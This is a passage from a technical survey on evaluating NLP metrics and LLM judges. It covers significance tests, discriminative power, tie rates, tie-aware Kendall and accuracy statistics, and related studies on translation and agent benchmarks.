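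Sakai's original procedure tested each pair separately. On the page for *BOOTS*, a toolkit that implements it, Sakai (2016) calls a randomised Tukey HSD test more appropriate because it covers all pairs at once. This test shuffles each item's scores among the systems, recalculates the system averages and records the gap between the highest and the lowest. After many shuffles, the p-value for a pair is the share of recorded gaps at least as large as that pair's real difference. Because each difference is compared with the largest gap across all systems, the test needs no further correction for the number of pairs. In *Discpower*, a toolkit for the Tukey test, Sakai recommends plotting the p-values of all the pairs, which is more informative than counting how many fall below one cut-off.

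### A control with no real difference

Correcting for the number of pairs does not help if the p-values are wrong. A good way to check them is to run one system twice with different random seeds, score both sets of outputs and apply the same test. The runs differ on individual items but come from the same system, so an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. If the test is valid, four or more of 20 independent comparisons would be significant only 1.6% of the time.

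Too many significant results may mean that the items are not independent. Suppose a system translates five-sentence documents, and a run that does well on one sentence tends to do well on the whole document, so that the differences within a document correlate at 0.5. A test that treats each sentence as a separate item underestimates the standard error by a factor of √3 and finds a significant difference in about 26% of comparisons of a system with itself, instead of 5%. Resampling whole documents fixes this.

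With an LLM judge, the scoring can also create false differences. If the judge scored one system's outputs in March and another's in June, after an update to the underlying model, the gap between them might come from the update. Scoring one set of outputs in both batches would reveal this. A metric that always gives the same text the same score will show no difference when identical outputs are rescored, so the control needs a fresh run of the system.

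Simulated data can serve the same purpose. Gao, Sicilia and Shi generated data with no true difference to check two tests that combine human ratings with metric scores. In small samples, the test that assumed a normal distribution could produce too many false positives, but the permutation test, which relies on random reshuffling, was reliable.

### What changes the result besides the metric

The number of system pairs a metric separates depends heavily on the number of items. In the example above, the difference of 0.02 has a p-value of 0.16 with 50 items, 0.046 with 100, and less than 0.001 with 400. With 100,000 items, a difference of only 0.001 would be significant, although people reading the outputs might not notice it. In *Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes*, a review of 1,055 information retrieval papers, Sakai (2016) calls an experiment overpowered if it is so large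 that even tiny differences are significant, and underpowered if it is likely to miss real ones. With enough items, almost any metric, even one that only counts words, will separate almost every pair of systems.

Variance matters as much as the size of the differences. Multiplying all of a metric's scores by 100 doesn't change any p-value, because the average difference and its standard deviation grow together. Reducing random noise can lower the p-value. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.10 combines real variation between items (0.08) with randomness in an LLM judge's scores (0.06). Averaging four runs of the judge halves the random part and lowers the p-value from 0.046 to about 0.02. Even unlimited runs would only lower it to about 0.012, whereas adding items can keep lowering it.

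The choice of systems also affects the result. *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Sakai, 2007) used 15 systems, one from each team in a search competition, because two entries from the same team could be extremely similar and hard to separate. A very bad system is easy to separate from the others, so including one raises the share of pairs separated. If a metric separates 68 of 105 pairs (65%), one such system adds 15 separated pairs and raises the share to 69%.

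Sakai's results also show how much a metric's discriminative power depends on the test set and the significance level. The table compares Q-measure and nDCG, two metrics for ranked lists of documents that give more credit for relevant documents near the top. Sakai created Q-measure, and nDCG is an older metric, used here in its default setting. The Chinese test set had 50 search topics and the Japanese test set had 47.

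| Test set and level | Q-measure | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 0.05 | 79 of 105 (75%) | 74 of 105 (70%) |
| Chinese, 0.01 | 68 of 105 (65%) | 59 of 105 (56%) |
| Japanese, 0.05 | 77 of 105 (73%) | 68 of 105 (65%) |
| Japanese, 0.01 | 57 of 105 (54%) | 61 of 105 (58%) |

Q-measure separated more system pairs than nDCG in three of the four comparisons. nDCG separated more in the fourth, which used the Japanese data and the 0.01 significance level, so someone who ran only that comparison would have concluded that nDCG was the more discriminating metric. Because both metrics scored the same search results, the difference in discriminative power needs its own confidence interval, which researchers can get by resampling the topics and repeating the whole procedure.

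### How large a score difference has to be

Sakai's method also estimates how large a difference in average scores must be to reach significance. For Q-measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, the required difference on the Chinese data was about 0.10 at the 0.01 level with 50 topics.

Translation researchers have produced similar figures for their own metrics. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation's annual metrics competition looked at the score difference and p-value for each pair of translation systems. For each metric, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant result at each size of difference. They did this once with p-values from the metric's own scores and once with p-values from human ratings. The table shows the difference at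 which the probability reaches 80%, pooled over 14 language pairs:

| Metric | Significant by the metric's own scores | Significant by human ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| TASER-Ref (prompts OpenAI's o3) | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| COMETKiwi-22 (uses no reference) | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10.4 |

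A lead of 1 BLEU point is therefore probably significant, meaning that the same system would score higher on another sample of similar texts. But human raters are likely to find a significant difference only when the lead is about 3 points or more. The 1-point threshold measures how repeatable BLEU's ranking is, so a developer who wants to know whether people would notice the improvement needs the 3-point threshold.

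Pooling the figures obscures large differences between language pairs. In the 2024 competition, which analysed each pair separately, BLEU's own threshold was 0.97 for English to German, 0.93 for English to Spanish and 0.89 for Japanese to Chinese, all well above the 0.5 points that many researchers had considered sufficient. The threshold for human ratings was 5.4, 11 and 1.4 respectively, so a lead of 3 BLEU points would have been more than enough for Japanese to Chinese but far too little for English to Spanish.

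These thresholds also depend on the number of items and on the systems in the competition. Lavie and colleagues offer them as a guide to what the scores mean and warn against using them in place of a significance test or human evaluation.

### Separating metrics instead of systems

Researchers can also measure the discriminative power of a meta-metric, such as correlation with human ratings, by counting how many pairs of metrics it can separate. For each pair, a permutation test first calculates the difference between the two metrics' correlations with the human ratings. It then randomly decides, for each output, whether to swap the two metrics' scores, and recalculates the difference. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large as the original one. The scores need to be on a common scale before the test, because swapping a score out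 of 1 with a score out of 100 would distort both metrics' results.

Gao and colleagues used this test in 2024 on the twelve correlation measures described earlier. They had 32 metrics, and therefore 496 pairs, and six datasets divided into 30 subsets by quality and source. They defined discriminative power as the average p-value, so lower is better:

| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
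| All outputs pooled | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.125 |
| Within each input | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Within each system | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.381 |

An average p-value does not show how many pairs are significant. If nine of ten pairs have a p-value of 0.001 and the tenth has 0.9, the average is 0.09 and 90% of the pairs are significant. If all ten have a p-value of 0.09, the average is the same but no pair is significant.

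The pooled Pearson correlation came first, but results from Perrella and colleagues' sentinel metrics suggest that it gives higher scores to metrics that can predict which inputs are difficult, an ability that doesn't help in choosing between systems.

Rank correlations between system averages did worst, and the small number of systems is a likely reason. Translation researchers used pairwise accuracy, which is closely related to Kendall's coefficient and is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human ratings. With 14 systems there are 91 pairs, so pairwise accuracy can take only 92 values. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21 metrics for English-to-German translation had only 11 distinct values among them, and five of the metrics had the same value.

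Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes account of how certain each preference is. It uses one-sided p-values, which are near 0 when the first system is clearly better, near 1 when it is clearly worse, and 0.5 when the two are indistinguishable. With pʰ for the human ratings, pᵐ for the metric and N systems,

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \big|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

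Three invented pairs show the difference from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| Pair | Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| E and F | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

For A and B, the metric ranks the right system higher but with little confidence, so it loses some credit under soft pairwise accuracy. For C and D, neither the human ratings nor the metric clearly separates the two systems. Pairwise accuracy scores this pair as a complete failure, the same as the confident mistake on E and F, while the soft version gives it nearly full credit.

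On the English-to-German data, soft pairwise accuracy gave each of the 21 metrics a different value and separated 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics, compared with 108 for pairwise accuracy. Across six datasets, it separated 31% more pairs on average. Thompson and colleagues argue that rounding each preference to a win or a loss adds noise, and that their version measures much the same thing without that noise. Results from the 2025 competition support this. The two meta-metrics gave nearly identical scores, but soft pairwise accuracy divided the metrics into 20 ranks by statistical significance, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

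The p-values in soft pairwise accuracy, however, depend on the number of items as well as on the difference between two systems. With enough items, every real difference has a p-value close to 0 or 1, and soft pairwise accuracy becomes ordinary pairwise accuracy. Gao, Sicilia and Shi consider the soft version a heuristic because p-values measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better.

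Their own meta-metric comes from a different way of using metrics. In prediction-powered evaluation, people rate a small number of items and a metric scores those items along with many others. The estimated difference between two systems is

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{F}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{F}_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

where Ȳ is the average difference in human ratings, F̄ is the average difference in metric scores, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people prefer system A by 0.30 on the rated items. The metric prefers A by 2.0 on those items but by only 1.0 on the rest, which suggests that the rated items happened to favour A. If λ is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.30 + 0.1 × (1.0 − 2.0) = 0.20. If the rated items are a random sample, the two metric averages are equal in expectation. For a fixed λ, the adjustment therefore averages out to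 zero and adds no bias, even if the metric itself is biased.

When unrated items far outnumber rated ones and λ has its best value, the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about r². The correlation r is measured across items, between the two systems' difference in human ratings and their difference in metric scores. At r = 0.6, the reduction is 36%, so 64 rated items give as precise an estimate as 100 would without the metric. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the average of r² over all pairs of systems.

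In August 2026, Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared PPSR with four other meta-metrics. On the English-to-German data from the 2022 competition, 31 metrics made 465 pairs:

| Meta-metric | Pairs of metrics separated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 196 | 42% |
| Spearman | 284 | 61% |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 306 | 66% |
| Pearson | 355 | 76% |
| PPSR | 412 | 89% |

On all six of their datasets, PPSR separated the most pairs, and Pearson's correlation between system averages separated more than soft pairwise accuracy did. The share of pairs separated depends on which metrics are compared. Thompson and colleagues found that soft pairwise accuracy separated 78% of pairs on data from the same competition and language pair, but they left out metrics that use no reference.

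PPSR squares the correlation, which removes its sign, so a metric with r = −0.6 gets the same credit as one with r = 0.6. PPSR therefore doesn't measure agreement. Ignoring the sign makes sense when the goal is to save human ratings, since λ can be negative and a metric that is reliably wrong is still informative. Someone who plans to use a metric without human ratings needs a meta-metric that penalises the metric for preferring the worse system.

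### Separating systems in the wrong order

Discriminative power also does not measure whether a metric ranks systems in the right order. Multiplying all of a metric's scores by −1 reverses its ranking of the systems but leaves every two-sided p-value unchanged, so the original and reversed metrics have the same discriminative power.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. One nDCG setting that Sakai tested gives a relevant document the same credit at rank 100 as at rank 1, which makes little sense for a search engine. It still separated 68% of the system pairs on the Chinese data at the 0.05 level, compared with 73% for average precision, a standard search metric. Yet the Kendall correlation between the two metrics' rankings of systems was only about 0.5.

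COMETKiwi-22 is a more recent example. In the 2025 competition, a difference of 0.0046 in its scores was usually significant. But its soft pairwise accuracy averaged only 0.526 across the 14 language pairs, barely above the 0.509 of a source-only sentinel metric, which cannot tell systems apart. This may be partly because some of the translation systems had been trained to score well on similar metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, its accuracy rose to 0.551, which is still poor.

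Statistical significance only protects against errors that vary randomly from item to item. Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated 95% confidence intervals for the differences between translation systems from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the difference found by human raters. The other 70% are not all pairs that GEMBA ranked incorrectly, because it may have got the order of some pairs right but the size of the difference wrong. Adding more items would narrow the intervals without reducing GEMBA's bias.

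## Tie rates and what a tie costs

Discriminative power is a result for whole systems, but it depends on what happens on single items, where a metric often gives two systems the same score. The tie rate is the share of item-level comparisons that end this way. With K systems and M items,

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{2}{M\,K(K-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{i<k}\mathbf{1}\big[x_{ij}=x_{kj}\big]$$

where x with subscript ij is system i's score on item j, and the bracket counts 1 if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. If three systems score 4, 4 and 5 on an item, one of the three pairs is tied. The rate depends on the systems as well as the metric, since two strong systems tie more often than a strong and a weak one. Tie rates of different metrics are therefore comparable only on the same outputs.

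The formula counts only exact ties, so rounding changes the result. Scores of 0.8713 and 0.8714 become a tie when rounded to three decimals, and no reader would notice so small a difference in quality. A second tie rate can include any difference below a chosen margin. For an LLM judge, a natural margin is how much its score varies across repeated runs on the same text. A metric with few exact ties but many differences inside that margin makes fewer reliable distinctions than its exact tie rate suggests.

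### Where ties come from

Pass-or-fail scoring produces the most ties. If two systems pass shares p and q of the items and their failures are unrelated, they tie on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the items. Two systems that each pass half the items tie on 50% of them, and two that each pass 90% tie on 82%. In practice, the same items tend to be hard for both systems, which raises the tie rate further.

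Short rating scales also produce ties. A judge that spread its scores evenly over five levels would tie on 20% of random pairs. If it gave 60% of texts a 3 and divided the rest equally between 2 and 4, it would tie on 44%. Scores that cluster at the maximum produce ties on any scale. In the SummEval data, the median expert rating for fluency was the maximum for 86% of summaries, so two summaries picked at random would tie on that median at least 74% of the time.

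Some prompts for comparing two texts let the judge answer "tie", or offer "both good" and "both bad" instead. The tie rate then depends partly on how readily the judge picks a winner, which can differ greatly between models given the same prompt.

### The cost in a significance test

The sign test shows what ties cost because it uses only the number of wins. If two systems are equally good, each should win about half of the items that are not tied. The test statistic is

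$$z = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\sqrt{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}}$$

and a value beyond about 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose a metric compares systems A and B on 1,000 items and ties on 750. Of the other 250, A wins 150 and B wins 100. Now suppose a finer metric breaks 400 of the ties:

| What happens to the ties | A wins | B wins | Still tied | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
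| None broken | 150 | 100 | 750 | 3.16 |
| 400 broken, A wins 60% of them | 390 | 260 | 350 | 5.10 |
| 400 broken at random | 350 | 300 | 350 | 1.96 |

In the second row, the finer metric shows the same 60% advantage on the items that are no longer tied, which makes the evidence much stronger. The original metric would have needed 2,600 items to reach the same z. In the third row, the tie rate falls just as far, but the new differences are noise and the result is barely significant. A low tie rate is therefore good only when the new differences carry information.

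There is a break-even point between the two cases. If A wins a share w of the n items already decided, then breaking m ties leaves z unchanged when A wins a share v of them such that

$$2v - 1 = (2w-1)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n+m}+\sqrt{n}}$$

Here v is 0.538, so breaking the ties strengthens the evidence if A wins more than 53.8% of the newly decided items and weakens it if A wins fewer. The new differences can therefore strengthen the evidence even if they are less informative than the old ones.

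The bootstrap test keeps tied items as differences of zero instead of dropping them, but this hardly matters for pass-or-fail scores. The zeros reduce both the average difference and its standard error, and z in the first row would be about 3.18. Leaving out ties does change the apparent size of the advantage. A wins 60% of the decided items, but its pass rate is only five percentage points higher, so a win rate that leaves out ties should be reported with the tie rate.

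### Six measures of the same agents

The clearest test of whether broken ties carry information comes from AI agents doing multi-step tasks, not from written text. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared six measures on five families of benchmarks, including text adventures, office work and software engineering. The usual measure is the success rate, which records only whether the agent finished the task. Pass-or-fail measures like this are becoming more common. Diaz found terms for them in 8.9% of abstracts at EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, in 2022 and in 20.5% in 2025.

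The other five measures use more of the agent's record. Partial return is the share of the task completed. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, divides success by the number of steps. The remaining three compare two agents directly by when each reached a given level of progress:

- Lexicographic return looks at the highest level at which the agents differ and prefers the one that got there first.
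- Return-paired preference makes the same comparison at every level and adds up the results, weighted by how much progress each level represents.
- Interval-paired preference compares how long each agent took to get from one level to the next.

In an invented example, a task has four subgoals, each worth a quarter of the progress. Agent A reaches them at steps 2, 4, 6 and 12, and agent B at steps 3, 5, 8 and 10. Both finish, so they tie on success rate and partial return. Four other measures break the tie, but in different directions. SPL and lexicographic return rank B higher because it finished first. Return-paired preference ranks A higher by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, because A reached three of the four subgoals first, and interval-paired preference ranks A higher by 0.25.

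Diaz tested the significance of each difference between systems with a bootstrap. The table gives percentages, with the first three columns averaged over the five benchmark families:

| Measure | Tied comparisons | Significant pairs (Benjamini–Hochberg) | Significant pairs (Holm) | Known order recovered | Recovered and significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74.9 | 58.5 | 45.0 | 12.8 | 0 |
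| Partial return | 49.7 | 73.4 | 56.5 | 12.8 | 0 |
| SPL | 63.4 | 60.2 | 39.0 | 91.8 | 48.1 |
| Lexicographic return | 33.9 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 95.6 | 61.6 |
| Return-paired preference | 34.8 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 94.2 | 63.2 |
| Interval-paired preference | 35.1 | 73.8 | 53.3 | 95.8 | 62.5 |

The three direct comparisons cut the tie rate from 74.9% to about 35%, and return-paired preference raised the share of significant pairs from 58.5% to 78.4%. But fewer ties did not always mean more significant pairs. SPL tied less often than the success rate but separated fewer pairs under Holm's stricter correction. The clearest example is the text adventures, where return-paired and interval-paired preference had almost identical tie rates (23.0% and 23.2%), but with Holm's correction return-paired preference separated 44.2% of system pairs and interval-paired preference only 5.5%.

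To check for false differences, Diaz treated two runs of the same model on each text adventure as runs of different models. None of the six measures showed a significant difference after correction. This supports the significance test, but it doesn't show that the broken ties were informative, because a measure that broke ties at random would also pass. Splitting the data into random halves gives better evidence on this point. The correlation between the halves' results for pairs of systems rose from 0.75 for the success rate to 0.83 for lexicographic return and return-paired preference, whereas breaking ties at random would have tended to lower it.

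The last two columns come from a test where the correct ranking of agents is known. In three simple grid worlds, Diaz started with a planner that always takes the best route and made 19 worse versions by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones. The 20 agents form 190 pairs per world, and in each pair the agent with fewer random actions should rank higher. The success rate ranked 12.8% of the pairs correctly because nearly all the agents finished their tasks and ties counted as failures.

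The other measures should therefore be compared with the 50% accuracy that coin tosses would achieve, not with 12.8%. When Diaz randomly deleted parts of the agents' records, the accuracy of the success rate rose towards 50% only because the deletions broke ties. Accuracies of about 95% are still far above 50%. The last column is stronger evidence because random tie-breaking would seldom produce significant differences in the right direction.

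### Whether faster is better

All these gains from timing assume that when two agents get equally far, the faster one is better. The known-order test cannot check this assumption, because random actions waste steps and so slow an agent almost by definition. Diaz acknowledges that the test needs repeating on realistic tasks and that speed may not be desirable in some domains. For example, an agent that checks its work before finishing takes more steps and may be the better choice.

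A small example from the same study shows how much depends on the assumption:

| Task | A: steps to success | B: steps to success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | failed |

A has the higher success rate and the lower average time on completed tasks (7.2 steps against 7.75). Diaz considers this misleading because B was faster on four of the five tasks. But B was only one step faster on each of those, and it failed the fifth. Lexicographic return never reverses the success-rate ranking on a single task, but across these five tasks it ranks B above A by four to one. Someone who mainly needs the tasks done would choose A.

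Much of the improvement in discriminative power does not depend on the assumption. Partial return, which ignores time, accounts for about three-quarters of the rise from 58.5% to 78.4%. On the text adventures, partial return separated 80.9% of pairs with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, slightly more than return-paired preference. Timing mattered most on the software benchmarks, which recorded only success and the number of steps. Including it there raised the share of pairs separated from 55.6% to 78.0%.

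The equivalent for text would be to break ties between summaries by preferring the shorter one. This would remove nearly all ties, separate many systems, and pass the same-model check, because two runs of one system produce summaries of about the same average length. But it would improve the metric only if brevity were part of the quality being measured.

### Finer scores from LLM judges

LLM judges offer a way to break ties without adding a new criterion. In their paper on the G-Eval judge, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one digit usually dominated the scores, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models kept to whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. They replaced the printed score with an average over the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each:

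$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 2, 3 and 4 for one summary, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8.

On SummEval, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with experts from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how the coefficient handles ties.

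The smaller gain for GPT-4 may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues estimated its probabilities. These were not available at the time, so they sampled 20 scores per summary and averaged them, which breaks some ties at random. Two summaries that both had the first set of probabilities above should tie, but their averages would differ about 90% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested directly whether weighted scores break ties correctly. Judges scored pairs of chat replies from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning first. For the pairs that tied on the most likely score, the researchers checked how often the weighted average favoured the reply that people preferred:

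| Judge | Dataset | Pairs tied on the most likely score | Weighted average right on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 21% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 35% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 45% | 71% |

Coin tosses would get 50%, so the broken ties carried real information. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the broken ties explain nearly all of the improvement in overall accuracy. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%, with ties counted as half right. These judges date from 2024, but the check is easy to repeat on any model that reports probabilities. However, every pair had a clearly preferred reply, so the test could not penalise the weighted average for separating two replies that were equally good.

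Asking for a finer scale is a less dependable way to reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues changed the scale to 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on RewardBench (20% of pairs), because the model strongly favoured multiples of five. Rounding the weighted average to the nearest whole number on the same scale left ties on 3% of pairs. The unrounded average was right on 53% of those, so breaking the remaining ties gained almost nothing.

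Written reasoning also makes the score probabilities less informative, because the reasoning usually points to one score before the judge gives it. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted average was then right on 64% of tied pairs, down from 72% without reasoning.

The probabilities a judge assigns to its verdicts can serve the same purpose. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) describes a method that compares each summary with five synthetic ones, one for each score. The method then uses the probabilities of "better", "worse" and "similar" to calculate a weighted average of the five scores.

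Probabilities can also produce fine-grained scores that mean nothing. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only the answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one test, Qwen3-4B was about to answer the multiple-choice question itself with a letter in 118 of 120 cases. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling such probabilities to add up to 1 still gives a precise forecast that would rarely tie.

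In a larger test on three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked right and wrong answers no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.493. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. A low total is a warning but doesn't prove that the method failed, because in another of their tests rescaled probabilities ranked answers well despite a tiny total. Determining whether it failed requires a comparison with correct labels.

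### A judge that rarely chose

In one comparison of text generators, the judge that declared the most ties was also the least useful. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) examined diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together instead of writing them in order. Researchers usually score these models' output by generative perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to another language model. They showed that a repeated list of common words can score as well as a good model's output, so they also asked four LLM judges to compare outputs in pairs. The judges could prefer either text or declare a tie by answering "both good" or "both bad".

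| Judge | Tie rate | Range of ratings for generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 22% | 679 to 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 1220 to 1761 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 58% | 1216 to 1767 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93% | 1469 to 1532 |

The ratings use Elo, a chess system in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser and a tie counts as half a win. MiniMax-M3 gave the verdict "both bad" in almost every comparison. It rated text made of words drawn at random from the 64 most common tokens above most of the trained models, while the other three judges rated all such nonsense below every trained model. Franca and Tong also collected 300 human choices between short extracts. Across 12 trained models, Nemotron's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, while the correlation for MiniMax-M3 was negligible.

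Twelve models are too few for a precise comparison. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily look negligible in a sample this small. The human readers also read only 35 words of each text, while the judges processed up to 1,024 tokens. A high tie rate does not always make a judge useless, since DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano tied on more than half of their comparisons and still detected the nonsense.

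Too few decisions may not fully explain MiniMax-M3's result either. With 16,560 scheduled comparisons, a tie rate of 93% still leaves more than 1,100 decisions, nearly four times as many as the human raters made. But the rating system magnified the problem. One win between two equally rated generators changes the gap between them by 32 points, and MiniMax-M3's entire range for generated text was 63 points, so a couple of recent verdicts could reorder the ranking. Ties also keep moving the ratings closer together.

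MiniMax-M3 did separate human text from generated text, rating real human text at 1699, far above any model's. Its threshold for "good" apparently lay between the two, so it judged both a fluent model's text and a random list of words to be bad. Removing the "both bad" option would force a choice in these cases, and comparing the new verdicts with the human ones would show whether the judge can tell better generated text from worse.

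## How ties change the comparison with human judgements

A tie isn't always a failure to decide. Two error-free translations deserve the same score, and a metric that ranks one above the other is wrong. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, counted the ties in the 2022 metrics competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where experts had scored translations by marking errors under the MQM framework. The table gives the percentage of pairs of translations of the same source segment that received equal scores:

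| Language pair | Human experts | MetricX | COMET-22 | MaTESe | GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | GEMBA with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 53 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 69.6 |
| Chinese to English | 42 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 39.6 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| English to Russian | 44 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80.8 | 50.9 | 60.1 |

MetricX and COMET-22 return decimal numbers, so they almost never tie. MaTESe marks errors and adds up penalties, and GEMBA prompts a GPT model for a score, so both produce only a small set of values. Most ties in the human scores were between perfect translations. For English to German, such ties made up 40% of all pairs, and ties at other scores made up another 13%. Ties between perfect translations are likely to become more common as translation systems improve.

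### Five kinds of pair

To compare a metric's ranking with a human one, researchers sort the pairs of texts into five kinds and count each:

- C: concordant pairs, where the metric and the human prefer the same text.
- D: discordant pairs, where they prefer different texts.
- H: pairs that only the human ties.
- M: pairs that only the metric ties.
- B: pairs that both tie.

Kendall's original coefficient is C − D divided by the number of all pairs, which can't reach 1 if there are any ties. Later versions handle ties differently, and WMT has switched between several of them:

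| Version | Formula | Years in use at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M)) | 2021–2022 |
| 2010 version | (C − D − M) / (C + D + M) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | 2013 |
| 2014 version | (C − D) / (C + D + M) | 2014–2016 |

The three WMT versions of Kendall's tau leave out every pair that the human ties. When only the metric ties a pair, the 2010 version counts the tie as a mistake and the 2013 version leaves the pair out. The 2014 version in effect counts the tie as half right, because adding 1 to the coefficient and halving the result gives (C + M/2) / (C + D + M), where C is the number of pairs the metric orders as the human does, D is the number it orders the opposite way, and M is the number that only the metric ties.

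None of these formulas rewards a metric for recognising that two texts are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed pairwise accuracy with ties, which is the share of all pairs that the metric either orders correctly or correctly ties:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + B}{C + D + H + M + B}$$

Their own example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. If these are error points, four translations are perfect, one has a minor error and one has two. Metric 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it recognises the four perfect translations but reverses the other two. Metric 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders every unequal pair correctly but also ranks the four perfect translations. Six translations make 15 pairs:

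| | C | D | H | M | B | Tau-b | WMT versions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Metric 2 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Metric 1 misjudges one pair and Metric 2 misjudges six. But Metric 2 gets a perfect score under all three WMT versions, it also scores higher on Kendall's original coefficient (0.60 to 0.47), and the two metrics have nearly the same tau-b.

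Whether Metric 1 is better depends on the use. Metric 2's six errors are harmless to someone who only wants the best of the six translations, because any of the perfect ones will do, even if the metric ranks them arbitrarily. The errors matter to someone who reads a difference in scores as a difference in quality, for example to decide whether a new translation is worth adopting.

### Segments that drop out of the average

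Tau-b has another weakness when researchers compute it for each source segment and average the results. If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, the formula divides by zero and the coefficient is undefined. In practice, researchers leave such segments out of the average, so a metric's average can rise if it gives tied scores to all translations of the segments it would otherwise rank poorly.

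Suppose a metric's tau-b coefficients on three segments are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4, which average 0.2. If the metric gave every translation of the third segment the same score, that segment's coefficient would be undefined and left out of the average. The average would then rise to 0.5, although the metric would have provided less information. Deutsch and colleagues showed this effect with real data by sorting MetricX's scores into a few equal-width bands. The average tau-b rose substantially, but it was computed over fewer segments.

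The problem also affected metrics that were not designed to exploit it. For English to German, MaTESe had a higher tau-b than MetricX (0.281 to 0.270), but its average covered 773 segments and MetricX's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, MetricX scored 0.296. Counting undefined segments as zero would unfairly penalise a metric for tying translations that really are equal or nearly so. Accuracy is always defined, so the average includes every segment.

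### The same metrics under five statistics

The choice of statistic changes which metrics look best. The table gives English-to-German results for six of the 18 metrics that Deutsch and colleagues ranked, including an artificial one that always gives the same score. The last column uses tie calibration, which is explained below.

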